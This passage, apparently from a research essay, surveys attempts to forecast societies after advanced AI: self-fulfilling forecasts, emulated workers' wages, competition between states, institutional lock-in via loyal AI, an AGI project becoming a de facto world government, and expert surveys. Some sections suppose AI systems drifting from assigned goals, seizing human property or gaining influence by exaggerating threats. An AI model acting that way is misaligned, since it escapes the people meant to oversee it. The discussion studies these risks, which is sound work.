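| 53.3% | 53.3% |

The original forecast of 80 per cent will be wrong once it is published, but 53.3 per cent will still be correct after publication, which makes it what mathematicians call a fixed point.

A fixed point, where the real risk equals the published one, must exist if the real risk changes smoothly with the published one and both stay between 0 and 100 per cent. If the forecaster publishes 0, the real risk cannot be lower than the forecast, and at 100 it cannot be higher, so the two must be equal somewhere in that range. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty was making a correct private forecast, not publishing it.

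However, people do not always react smoothly to forecasts. Suppose the legislature passes reforms only if the published risk is above 50 per cent, and the reforms cut the real risk from 80 per cent to 30. Any published figure up to 50 leaves the real risk at 80, and any higher figure reduces it to 30, so no single figure can be correct. Threshold models give a reason to expect sudden jumps like this. The forecaster could publish two conditional forecasts instead, 80 per cent without the reforms and 30 per cent with them, and both would be correct.

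A sudden jump can also mean that more than one forecast would be correct. If a bank's customers all withdraw their money when they expect a run and leave it when they don't, a forecast of a run and a forecast of no run would each come true if customers believed it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite, such as drivers avoiding a busy road, "hermits". When everyone is a tracker, a forecast can come true because everyone believes it, so the forecaster mainly needs credibility.

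Even when a fixed point exists, the forecaster needs a great deal of information to find it. Palacio-Vera notes that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model the forecaster has to know how people will respond to the forecast and how far they will believe it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a more general model of an economy a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow range of data. The 1954 proofs show that public forecasts need not defeat themselves, but they do not help much with a forecast for 2065, because nobody knows how governments and voters will react to warnings about AI.

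### Reactions to AI before it arrives

Jedlička thinks these reactions could be large enough to change the course of AI. His August 2026 paper distinguishes a technological singularity, a threshold such as the arrival of AGI, from a "social singularity", a sudden break in society that happens because people expect the technological one. He argues that people can act on their expectations years before AI reaches the threshold, whereas many writers assume that society changes after the technology arrives. To count as a social singularity, the response has to be powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, which excludes ordinary protests and slow regulation.

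He criticises Kulveit and colleagues' account and a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which smaller harms from AI build up until society collapses. In both, he says, the feedback only makes matters worse, and people hardly resist. He expects conflict between people who depend on AI for their living and people who have lost work or independence to it. He compares current protests with those of the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, but notes that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise. He also expects countries to diverge. For example, the European Union's welfare states might soften job losses, while China's Communist Party could control both the technology and public debate about it.

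The Luddites are an awkward precedent for Jedlička's argument because they did not stop the machines, and he concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that resistance would succeed, since automated security forces could suppress it. Jedlička's argument is strongest for the years before such forces exist, so the two accounts could describe different periods. His argument is also difficult to disprove, because he allows that a social singularity might stop AI, fail to stop it, or strengthen existing governments if they suppress the unrest, and that things might change gradually for years before any upheaval. He gives no probabilities and says that his framework is not a complete predictive model, so it gives forecasters more possibilities to consider without helping them choose between them.

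Some politicians are already responding to AI that does not yet exist. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. Newsweek reported that in a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a ban. The bill has not become law, so the political response so far falls well short of a social singularity.

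If such a law passed and governments enforced it, many forecasts of when AGI will arrive would be too early. Its chance of passing may depend partly on those forecasts, since voters are more likely to support a ban if they think superintelligence is two years away rather than forty. But an early date might also persuade companies and investors to build faster, either to beat their rivals or to finish before a ban. Nobody has measured how strong these two reactions are, so it is unclear whether publishing an early date for AGI makes it more or less likely to arrive by then.

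## The case that theory can still predict distant societies

Accidents matter less where a strong force pushes every society in the same direction. People who think theory can help predict societies unlike any in the historical record usually give one of three reasons. Supply and demand may apply to almost any kind of agent, competition may eliminate all but a few kinds of state, and AGI may allow whichever institution is in charge to last almost indefinitely.

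### Copied workers and their wages

The economist Robin Hanson made the most detailed attempt at such a prediction in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. An "em", short for emulation, is a software copy of a particular person's brain that thinks and behaves as that person would. Hanson assumes that engineers can make ems cheaply, otherwise changes as little as possible, and applies standard results from social science to work out what follows for wages, cities, law, love, religion and much else.

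His central result is that wages will fall close to subsistence. Suppose that a million engineers earn $100,000 a year each, and that an em of one of them costs $5,000 a year to run, mostly for computers, energy and cooling. Whoever makes an em engineer gains $95,000 a year, so people will make more. Employers have less valuable work for each extra engineer, so the wage falls. If it halves whenever the number of engineers quadruples, then:

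wage = $100,000 ÷ √(number of engineers in millions)

| Engineers | Yearly wage | Gain from one more copy | All engineers' wages together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $100,000 | $95,000 | $100 billion |
| 4 million | $50,000 | $45,000 | $200 billion |
| 100 million | $10,000 | $5,000 | $1 trillion |
| 400 million | $5,000 | $0 | $2 trillion |

At 400 million engineers, another copy would earn only what it costs to run, so copying stops. Engineers' total earnings are then 20 times what they were, although each engineer earns a twentieth as much. Even if most engineers refuse to be copied, the result changes little, because one good engineer who agrees is enough. Biological engineers would have to compete at $5,000 a year, so Hanson expects humans to live on their investments instead, much as retired people do now.

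The same reasoning applies to AI that is nothing like a human brain, as long as people can copy it cheaply. If running costs fell fourfold a year, in line with Genewein and colleagues' estimate, the $5,000 floor would drop to about $5 in five years.

### Freedom, growth and redesigned minds

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, objected in the Washington Monthly that Hanson expects societies to settle quickly on the most efficient arrangement. Farrell argues that companies in real markets grow alike at least as much because of politics and people's preference for others like themselves as because of efficiency. He thinks social scientists can identify the forces that limit the range of possible futures, but can't predict which one will happen.

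Farrell finds Hanson unclear on whether ems would be free or enslaved. Hanson sometimes suggests that ems would find out if someone had enslaved them and would refuse to cooperate, which would lead to something like a free labour market. Farrell points to Hannu Rajaniemi's novels, in which people use similar technology to build vast hierarchies of exploitation by reshaping and breaking copied minds. An em might end up with roughly its running costs in either world, so the wage forecast could be right in both, and we still couldn't tell from it whether the workers can vote.

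Bryan Caplan, an economist at Hanson's university, accepts the technology for the sake of argument but deduces a different society from it. On Econlib he argues that employers would copy humble workaholics who never complain, rather than typical people. If so, most of the details Hanson infers from ordinary human behaviour would be roughly the opposite of the truth. Caplan also thinks employers might threaten ems with pain. Employers of free workers rarely try this because the workers would leave, but Stalin's nuclear scientists could not leave, and fear motivated them powerfully.

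The two economists disagree most about growth. Hanson assumes that the em economy doubles every month, which would multiply it by 4,096 in a year. He bases this partly on how fast machines might build copies of themselves and on how much faster industrial economies have grown than farming ones. Caplan expects zoning rules, scarce resources and slow human helpers to limit growth, and would be amazed if ems even doubled the present rate. If the world economy now grows by 3 per cent a year, doubling that rate would make it 1.06 times as large after a year.

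Caplan also doubts Hanson's hope that ems would leave human investors alone. Hanson's ems live through millennia in one calendar year, or roughly a hundred generations. If each generation has only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance that it happens within a year is:

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 39 per cent

Over ten years the risk is more than 99 per cent, assuming that each generation's risk is independent. But if the 0.5 per cent mostly reflects doubt about whether ems would ever want to do such a thing, a hundred peaceful generations would be good evidence that they don't. Caplan himself expects ems to be docile and pose no serious threat.

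Rafal Smigrodzki, another of Hanson's critics, thinks ems would not stay human for long. He argues that someone who could edit their own mind and test the changes on millions of copies would probably do so, and that much of the research on human society would then no longer apply. Hanson replies in *Social Science Critics* that evolution left the brain large, tangled and hard to redesign, so useful changes would come slowly. He adds that economic models already describe quite alien creatures, "selfish rational strategic agents who never forget or make mistakes". If models of such agents help explain people today and thousands of years ago, he argues, they can plausibly explain ems.

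### Wages, families and parliaments

Hanson's reply is convincing about prices. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that even people who choose at random from what they can afford will, on average, buy less of something when its price rises. Since this result holds both for perfect calculators and for people who choose at random, it has a fair chance of holding for software. The wage argument also assumes very little about psychology. It works as long as someone wants to make money from copying and nobody can stop them.

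Predicting family life requires knowing much more about the beings involved. One of Hanson's readers expected economics to describe extraterrestrials, but did not expect them to form couples or organise themselves as humans do. People marry and raise children partly because of human hormones and the time a child takes to grow up. An em (an emulated human brain) may keep the desire for a family even if it can copy itself in an afternoon, but an AI that never had a body has no obvious reason to want one.

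Government is even harder to predict. Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]* describes *The Age of Em* as a wager that much of social theory is universal, so that commodity markets in the Klingon Empire would work as they did in Babylon. Musgrave, a political scientist, admires the attempt but notes that the book's longest discussion of war is two and a half pages long. Ems who care about status, clan and property would have many reasons to fight. War could lead to central authorities with coercive power, and Hanson has no developed theory of how such a state would behave.

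Even the wage forecast depends on government, because a state might be able to stop people from copying workers. In the example above, an effective minimum wage of $20,000 would end the copying at 25 million engineers instead of 400 million. Employers might then move the work to a country without the law, so the minimum wage would last only if enough countries adopted it or could keep the work at home. Wages are therefore easier to predict than families or governments, but mainly on the condition that people may copy workers freely, which is the kind of thing legislatures decide. Under that condition, the workers' pay will fall towards the cost of running them.

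### Whether good societies can compete

A forecaster would not need a full theory of the state if competition allowed only a few kinds of state to survive. In his July 2025 talk "Can Goodness Compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether agents who care about things like beauty, leisure and the weak must eventually lose to agents who care only about power.

Carlsmith distinguishes whether workers can compete from whether the values they serve can. Parents who are bad at fighting can still act on their love for their children by hiring a security guard. Similarly, he expects humans to become uncompetitive at almost every job, but AI systems might still compete on behalf of human values. The remaining danger is that some values make it harder to compete, even when AI systems do the work.

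Not every kind of harmful competition has this cause. In an arms race, both sides would rather have smaller arsenals, so a reliable agreement would help them both. Carlsmith describes a harder case, an agent he calls a "locust", which wants only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. There is no agreement that a locust would prefer to the race. It might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. Even an agent that wanted to turn the universe into paperclips would not do that, because it would have nothing left to make paperclips from.

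States could face milder versions of the same problem. A government that will not lie, or that stops to consider whether its plans are right, may lose to one without those scruples. Carlsmith also warns that the evidence that free societies compete well covers only about a century and a small sample of possible political systems.

Ruthless agents might not win everything. A commenter on the talk gave about an 80 per cent chance that defence will be easier than attack in space, in which case a gentler society could survive next to ruthless ones. Beren (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, asks how human values might survive among many competing AIs. Other animals share many human values, which suggests that competition has favoured those values more than once. Carlsmith doubts that there is a single scale of competitiveness. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses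 to it on land, and if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, competition may never produce a final winner.

Selection may also be too slow to matter by 2065. Suppose that ruthless states have 10 per cent of the world's economic power in 2026 and that their power grows 1 per cent a year faster than everyone else's. By 2065 they would have only 14 per cent. If AI raised their advantage to 10 per cent a year, they would have 82 per cent. Selection favours ruthless states in both cases, so a forecaster who knew only that could not say whether they would dominate by 2065. Carlsmith limits his argument to the very long term and says that the next hundred years are "up for grabs".

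### Bronze, iron and the welfare of citizens

The political scientist Morgan MacInnes, with Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, applied the selection argument to states in a 2024 paper, *Anarchy as Architect*. According to notes on a later talk by MacInnes, in Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. A society's institutions affect how well its people live.
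2. They also affect how well the society competes with others.
3. Competition therefore selects among institutions, and those it favours may be bad for the people who live under them.

A new technology can make this worse even if it makes every society more capable. Suppose a state survives only if its strength is within two points of the strongest kind of society any rival has adopted. The scores below are invented.

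| Kind of society | How well people live | Strength before the technology | Strength after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacifist | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Liberal | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Regimented | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Before the technology arrives, liberal and regimented states can both survive, and people in the best surviving society have a score of 7. The technology makes all three kinds of society stronger, but only regimented states are then strong enough to survive, so the best available score falls to 3. A liberal state would have to regiment its people or risk conquest by a state that had done so.

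The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on AI and the social contract, recounts one of the paper's historical examples. Bronze made excellent weapons but was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield, and power became concentrated. Iron was much more plentiful. Once smiths could work it, rulers could arm many ordinary men, and power and wealth spread more evenly. AI might resemble bronze if only a few organisations can afford the best systems, or iron if almost anyone can run them. The theory applies to both cases, but a forecaster has to know which one will arise.

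The strongest evidence for selection comes from farming. The historian Ian Morris, whom *The Intelligence Curse* cites, found that almost all farming societies were hierarchical, unlike the foraging societies before them. Farmers in Mexico and Peru had no contact with farmers in Egypt or China, yet rulers, priests and compulsory labour appeared in all four places. Someone who understood the forces at work might have predicted hierarchy when farming began. They would have had much more trouble predicting the date, since people in the Middle East farmed for more than 5,000 years before the first states appeared there.

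Schaeffer, a computer scientist who attended MacInnes's talk, wrote that he could not tell whether it was "full of platitudes" or clearly wrong. His difficulty is understandable, because the first two steps are close to obvious and the third matters only if the pressure is strong. Conquest has been rare since 1945, and many small countries with weak armies have treated their citizens well. The two-point margin in the example would be far too narrow for these countries.

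### The number of rivals

Liam Patell, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, replied directly to MacInnes at the same workshop. He used evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread, to argue that citizens' welfare can survive competition under some conditions. The Schwartz Reisman Institute gives the example of a world with only two competing states.

The standard theory of repeated games suggests one reason why the number might matter, although this is not Patell's own model. Suppose that each government gets 3 points a year while every state protects its citizens, and 1 point a year once every state has cut those protections to compete harder. A government that makes cuts first gains an extra 2 points from each rival for one year, and then the rivals do the same. With one rival, it gets 5 points in the first year and 1 point in every later year. If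 a government values next year's points at a fraction *d* of this year's, it will prefer to protect its citizens when:

3 ÷ (1 − *d*) > 5 + *d* ÷ (1 − *d*)

With two states, this is true when *d* is above one half, meaning that each government values next year more than half as much as this year. With *n* states, the first to make cuts gains from more rivals at once, so *d* has to be above (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*. That is 80 per cent for five states and 90 per cent for ten. A ruler who fears a coup next month may not value the future that much.

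Having more rivals also makes it more likely that at least one will make cuts whatever the others do. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so, a state with one rival faces a 10 per cent risk of a race, and a state with nine faces a 61 per cent risk.

Even with two states, restraint is only one possible outcome. If each expects the other to cut protections, both will do so, and neither will gain by stopping alone. According to the organisers' *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Patell's result is that an equilibrium that maintains welfare exists. This is weaker than predicting that states will reach it. Competition between the two Cold War powers both helped and harmed their citizens. American officials supported civil rights partly because segregation embarrassed them abroad, while Soviet citizens went without consumer goods so that their government could afford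 its army.

Some evidence suggests that the number of rivals affects how hard they compete. Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* uses two centuries of data to show that countries adopted new technology faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. The Harris School of Public Policy's *New Research Finds Competition Can Make the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* reports a similar result from a formal model of AI companies, in which each company puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more companies enter. Both studies support the claim about competitive pressure, but the claim about welfare remains open because neither measures what happens to citizens.

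Researchers disagree about how many serious rivals there will be. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts several. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a race between the United States and China. A RAND report on "decisive economic advantage" describes how an early leader might reinvest its gains from AI until nobody else could catch up.

| Serious rivals | Pressure on governments | What the theory leaves open |
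|---|---|---|
| Many | Strong, because any one of them can start a race | Which kind of state competes best once it has AI |
| Two | Weaker, if each can see what the other does and respond | Whether they settle on restraint or on a race |
| One power and no rivals | Little or none from outside | Who controls that power and what they want |

If parliaments slow a state down, someone who expects many rival powers should therefore worry that competition will weaken parliaments, while someone who expects a single dominant power should worry much less about competition and much more about who runs that power.

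### How an institution might last for millions of years

If one power did come to dominate, it might be able to stay in place for a very long time. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible to build an institution that faithfully pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

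The institution would first have to preserve its goals. Written laws lose meaning over time because nobody can ask the people who wrote them what they would have thought of a new problem. An AI system that had discussed thousands of difficult cases with the founders could answer such questions, and software can last much longer than people. Suppose each stored copy of the data has a 1 per cent chance of damage in a year. If the institution keeps three copies and trusts the majority, the chance of an error falls to 0.03 per cent, and with five copies it is about 0.001 per cent. The copies must be in different places, because one earthquake could destroy every copy in a building.

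The institution would then need AI systems that carried out those goals. Present institutions have to rely on people, who also want status, money and safety. AI systems might have fewer competing desires, and their makers could test them in simulated emergencies before giving them power. But an AI's values might slowly change as it learns from experience. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that the institution could wake an unaltered copy of the original system for each important decision, brief several copies in different ways and let them discuss the answer. It could also regularly reset systems that do routine work. A very cautious institution might forbid kinds of philosophy that could change anyone's mind.

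Finally, the institution would have to stop anyone from overthrowing it. Governments have usually fallen for reasons that AGI might remove:

- **Foreign attack.** Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because Germany lost a war. A government with no serious rivals would not face this danger.
- **Ageing and death.** New leaders bring new ideas, but AI systems do not grow old. This may matter less than it seems, because an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would rule only about four years longer.
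- **New technology.** Printing helped Protestantism to spread. A power that already controls most of the world's AI could probably adopt any useful invention before a small opposition group could benefit from it.
- **Rebellion.** Loyal machines would not join a revolt or stand aside, as soldiers and officials can.

The authors consider the arguments about storage and defence solid. They are less sure about keeping AI loyal, because nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI system a goal, and they cannot rule out every way in which its values might drift. They are most confident that an institution could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stopping all progress. They think a society that lasts a trillion years is more likely than not to be feasible, apart from the risk of meeting aliens.

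Carlsmith gives reasons to doubt that anyone could control a society so completely. Its rulers would have to foresee new kinds of threat, prevent conflict among their own agents, and stop competition at every level. Departments, ideas and individual AI systems may compete even when states do not. For example, if an AI security service gains influence by exaggerating threats, the institution may gradually come to serve the service's interests. Total control might prevent this, but Carlsmith fears it would also bring tyranny or stagnation.

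Finnveden and his co-authors say they are mostly arguing about what is feasible, not what is likely. Lock-in could begin with a dominant government that at first aims only to survive for a few decades, then invests in making itself last for centuries. An observer in 2065 might see nothing unusual about such a government, even if it was already on the way to lasting for a million years.

### From an AGI project to a world government

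A dominant power might appear without anyone planning it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short research note, describes how the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. Whoever runs the project decides what its AI systems obey and, by default, what their successors obey. If AGI then quickly improves itself into something far more capable than people, the project may be able to automate most of the economy, build an army and disarm every other country before anyone can respond. The project would then decide whether to share its power.

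This depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement continues, how much of it happens inside one organisation, and who runs the project. A private company is the least likely to succeed, because its own government can watch it and take it over by force. A single government could face threats of war from other countries, or lose access to the parts it needs to make computer chips. An alliance that included most of the chip industry would have fewer of these weaknesses.

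The note presents these ideas as work in progress, and one of the other possibilities it lists is that not much happens because competitors soon catch up. It argues that if a world government is a real possibility, the case is stronger for a project led by several democratic governments under temporary rules, which they would have to renegotiate after a fixed number of years. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, began this way. Countries outside the proposed project would receive large benefits and believable promises that nobody would violate their sovereignty.

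The note also recommends giving each member country a fixed share of the votes, so that none could take control by multiplying its digital or human citizens. Giving every country one vote would also prevent this, but it would give each of about a hundred small countries at least 100 times as much power per person as the United States. Fixed shares, however, could become very unfair as populations changed.

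Elected legislatures could continue under such a government but decide much less. A national parliament might have about as much influence over armies and advanced AI as a city council has now. If the member governments still answered to their parliaments, voters would keep some indirect control over the project, but a single leader who controlled it could ignore every parliament in the world.

### What lasts and what wins

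Forecasters can have good reason to expect that some institution will become permanent without knowing which one. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering a very stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 1 per cent a year, the chance that it has done so is 32 per cent by 2065 and more than 99 per cent after 500 years.

Suppose this 1 per cent consists of a 0.6 per cent chance that a democracy locks itself in and a 0.4 per cent chance that a dictatorship does. If lock-in happens, there is a 60 per cent chance that it preserves democracy. If the two chances are 0.2 and 0.8 per cent instead, the chance of lock-in is still 1 per cent, but the chance that it preserves democracy if it happens is only 20 per cent. Forethought's argument concerns the total rather than the split, which depends on who gains power first and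 what they want. Forethought stresses that many different values could become permanent. For example, a system could protect elections for ever and leave everything else to the voters.

Selection arguments have a similar gap, even where scholars agree about the selection pressure. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, explains why sovereign states with fixed borders outcompeted other kinds of organisation in Europe. Their rulers could standardise things such as weights and measures, which helped trade and so helped pay for wars. One of the losers was the Hanseatic League, an alliance of trading towns that held its last general assembly in 1669. The explanation is persuasive in hindsight, but a merchant in Lübeck in 1400 could have known that war and trade would reward strong organisations and still expected the League to be one of them.

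The same competitive pressure can also favour different institutions in different conditions. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* finds that competition produces large, loosely run empires where states have little contact with one another, and large, centralised states where they have a lot of contact. AI could increase centralisation by making distant provinces easier to rule from the capital, or reduce it by making small communities better able to run themselves.

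Some theorists do predict which institution will prevail. Wendt (2003) argues in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* that people's struggle for recognition, together with increasingly destructive war, will eventually lead to a single world state. This resembles the outcome in Forethought's note, although Wendt's argument doesn't involve AI. But a world state could be a federation of parliaments or one person's dictatorship, and Wendt's theory doesn't specify when or how it would form.

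Where several stable outcomes are possible, early decisions may settle which one occurs, and people make those decisions when they know least about the consequences. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) uses the term "equilibrium selection risk" for the danger that introducing an AI system moves a society into a worse stable outcome, which it may then be unable to leave. Because the order of early events matters so much, a forecast for 2065 might become easier once a dominant power had automated its army and administration. If that happened in 2045 and the power still answered to an elected legislature, the legislature would probably have a better chance of lasting another 20 years than a forecaster could reasonably give it today.

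## What expert panels and scenarios can add

Theory may show which way competition or cheap labour pushes a society, but not which institution will survive. Governments still have to decide what to do about AI. Some ask experts for probabilities, some commission scenarios, and some look for policies that would work tolerably well in many futures and so don't require a forecast.

### Authoritarian governments among the ten largest economies

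LEAP, the panel that also forecasts when AGI will arrive, asked its members in its ninth survey (19 May to 10 June 2026) how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in the years up to 2040. China and Russia are authoritarian now, and the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada are not. The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the number to stay at about two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

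The panel also made forecasts assuming rapid AI progress, in which AI can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert gave about a 25 per cent chance that four or more of the ten will be authoritarian by 2040, and a 5 per cent chance that five or more will be. Those who gave higher numbers argued that rapid progress would improve tools for surveillance, censorship and repression.

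The experts seem to have treated each democracy's failure as a separate event. Suppose that China and Russia stay as they are and that each of the eight democracies has an independent 12 per cent chance of becoming authoritarian. The chance that at least two of them do is then 25 per cent, and the chance that at least three do is 6 per cent, very close to the panel's answers of 25 and 5 per cent. If a single cause brought down either several democracies or none, the two chances would be much closer together. If AI changes the same background conditions everywhere at once, the panel's 5 per cent looks low relative to its 25 per cent. The match could also be a coincidence, because the two figures are medians taken separately and possibly no single expert gave both.

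### What else comes with rapid AI

These results can't show how much rapid AI would damage democracy, partly because the forecast without conditions is a median and the forecasts for rapid AI are probabilities of an extreme outcome. A person could give a median forecast of two authoritarian states and a 25 per cent chance of four or more, and still think that AI makes no difference.

Even a like-for-like comparison would not isolate the effect of AI, because a world with rapid AI probably differs from other worlds in other ways too. For example, rivalry between the United States and China might both speed up AI and lead governments to suspend ordinary politics. The table shows 200 hypothetical futures in which only rivalry harms democracy and AI has no effect on it.

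| | Rapid AI | Slower AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Intense rivalry** | 40 futures, democracy fails in 12 | 60 futures, democracy fails in 18 |
| **Little rivalry** | 10 futures, democracy fails in 1 | 90 futures, democracy fails in 9 |
| **Chance that democracy fails** | 13 in 50, or 26% | 27 in 150, or 18% |

An expert who knew all this would correctly give 26 per cent for rapid AI and 18 per cent for slower AI. But a government that slowed AI down to cut the risk by those eight points would not reduce it at all. The opposite error is also possible. If a war over Taiwan slowed AI by cutting off the supply of chips, and also pushed several democracies into emergency rule, slow progress would look more dangerous than it is.

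The conditional forecast is enough for someone who only wants to know what to expect if AI speeds up. But deciding whether to speed AI up or slow it down requires an estimate of what would happen if AI progress changed and everything else stayed the same. Experts find that harder to judge, and nobody will ever be able to score their answers.

### An index from before AI

The panel's question relies on the Economist Intelligence Unit's *Democracy Index*, which scores 165 states and two territories out of 10 on electoral process, functioning of government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties. It then classifies each as a full democracy, flawed democracy, hybrid regime or authoritarian regime.

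The overall mark is essentially the average of the five category marks, and a country counts as authoritarian at 4 or below. If AI systems and the companies that own them made every real decision in a country, it could get 0 for the functioning of government but still get 9 in each of the other categories because elections and public life carried on. Its average would be 7.2, making it a flawed democracy, two classes above authoritarian. In practice the other marks would probably fall too, but the experts who do the marking might not give the 0, because elected ministers would still be signing the laws. LEAP's members could therefore forecast the number of authoritarian states correctly without anticipating this change.

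*AI amplified democratic backsliding*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that existing indices were designed for the threats democracies faced before AI, and that they register a threat only after it has done its damage. The essay describes a pilot index meant to do better. Scores run from 86.2 for Denmark to 28.6 for China, and the top of the ranking is largely as expected, with liberal democracies in all ten of the highest places.

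Democracy indices already disagree about fairly ordinary politics. The EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) reports that scores stabilised in 2025 after eight years of decline. Nord and colleagues, covering the same year, concluded that democracy for the average person in the world was back at its 1978 level. Both may be right, since the first describes the latest change and the second describes how far democracy has fallen, but someone forecasting "the state of democracy" would want to know which index will be used to score the forecast.

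The wording of a forecasting question can matter as much as measurement. In the same LEAP survey, the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count towards the question because both models had already been released. Forecasters who had expected governments to start blocking AI models therefore got no credit, even though they were broadly right.

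### Economists who assume the same AI

Experts might disagree about the future because they expect different things of AI or of society. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues tried to separate these two sources of disagreement in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took respondents eight hours on average.

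All the forecasters predicted how they expected the American economy to develop, then forecast it again under scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The scenarios specify only what AI can do, so forecasters had to judge how much people would use it.

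On average the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance. The table shows their median forecasts for 2050.

| | Recent figure | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Share of adults in the labour force | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 55.5% | 50% | 45% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |

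The AI specialists expected bigger changes under rapid progress, with growth of 5.3 per cent and a workers' share of 40 per cent. Every group's median was far below the 30 per cent yearly growth that some writers on transformative AI have discussed.

These forecasts bear on whether states will stop needing their citizens. The median economist expects that, if AI advances rapidly, more than half of American adults will still be in the labour force in 2050 and workers will still receive almost half of what the economy produces. A government in that position could not ignore its taxpayers, so the gloomier arguments about legislatures would not yet apply. But the economists were far from sure. Karger and colleagues pooled their answers and found about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45 per cent of adults would be in the labour force.

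Karger and colleagues compare the slow and rapid scenarios and attribute a loss of around 10 million workers by 2050 to AI. They add that this comparison does not cleanly measure cause and effect, for the same reason that LEAP's forecasts do not.

They then divided up the variance of the economists' forecasts (how widely the possible outcomes are spread), comparing the rapid-progress scenario with the other two combined.

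| Where the spread comes from | Growth in 2030 | Labour force share in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty, once AI progress is given | 79% | 57% |
| Disagreement between economists, once AI progress is given | 16% | 40% |
| Not knowing whether AI progress will be rapid | 5% | 4% |

About 95 per cent of the spread in these economists' forecasts would have remained even if they had known whether AI progress would be rapid. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about AI, not economics.

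Economists thought rapid progress unlikely, but a rough recalculation from the published figures suggests that this explains only a little of why the bottom row is small. They expected growth in 2030 to be about one percentage point higher with rapid AI, and they were very uncertain in either case (a standard deviation of about 2 points with rapid AI and 1.4 without). If they had given rapid progress a 50 per cent chance, the figure in the bottom row would have risen only from 5 per cent to about 8.

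Not all of the remaining uncertainty is social uncertainty about AI. Some of it concerns wars, ageing and immigration, which would make growth hard to forecast even without AI. Some is technical, because two people who both assume rapid progress may imagine robots with different abilities. Karger and colleagues think this technical part is minor, since forecasters who departed from the scenario mostly did so in the same direction, expecting faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. They also suspect that the historical charts in the survey pulled answers towards the past. Only about 3 per cent of the experts they contacted finished the survey, and probably few of those expected AI to go far beyond the rapid scenario. A sample with more such people might show more disagreement over AI itself. For the economists who did answer, better forecasts of AI would help surprisingly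 little in forecasting growth.

People who agree about what AI will do to the economy may still vote for quite different laws. Karger and colleagues asked economists and members of the public whether the government should guarantee a job to anyone who wants one. Fifty-seven per cent of the public said yes, compared with 14 per cent of economists, although the two groups' forecasts for growth and work were fairly similar.

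### How two teams built their scenarios

Scenario writers work out which questions matter, while experts on a panel answer questions that someone else has written. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, developed *Advanced AI Possible Futures* between August 2024 and April 2025. The team started with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI, kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One question is whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. Another is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, agree on binding limits.

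Nine such questions have 512 possible sets of answers (2⁹). The team discarded sets that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised them with 20 outside experts. This produced five main scenarios with alternative endings, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to a take-off in which people may lose control.

The team's main work was deciding which combinations to discard. For example, it ruled out an all-out AI race between the American and Chinese governments unless AI had already automated AI research. That judgement alone removes 128 of the 512 combinations, but it is open to doubt because governments sometimes race towards a technology that nobody has yet. The United States began building an atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany would build one, though Germany never came close.

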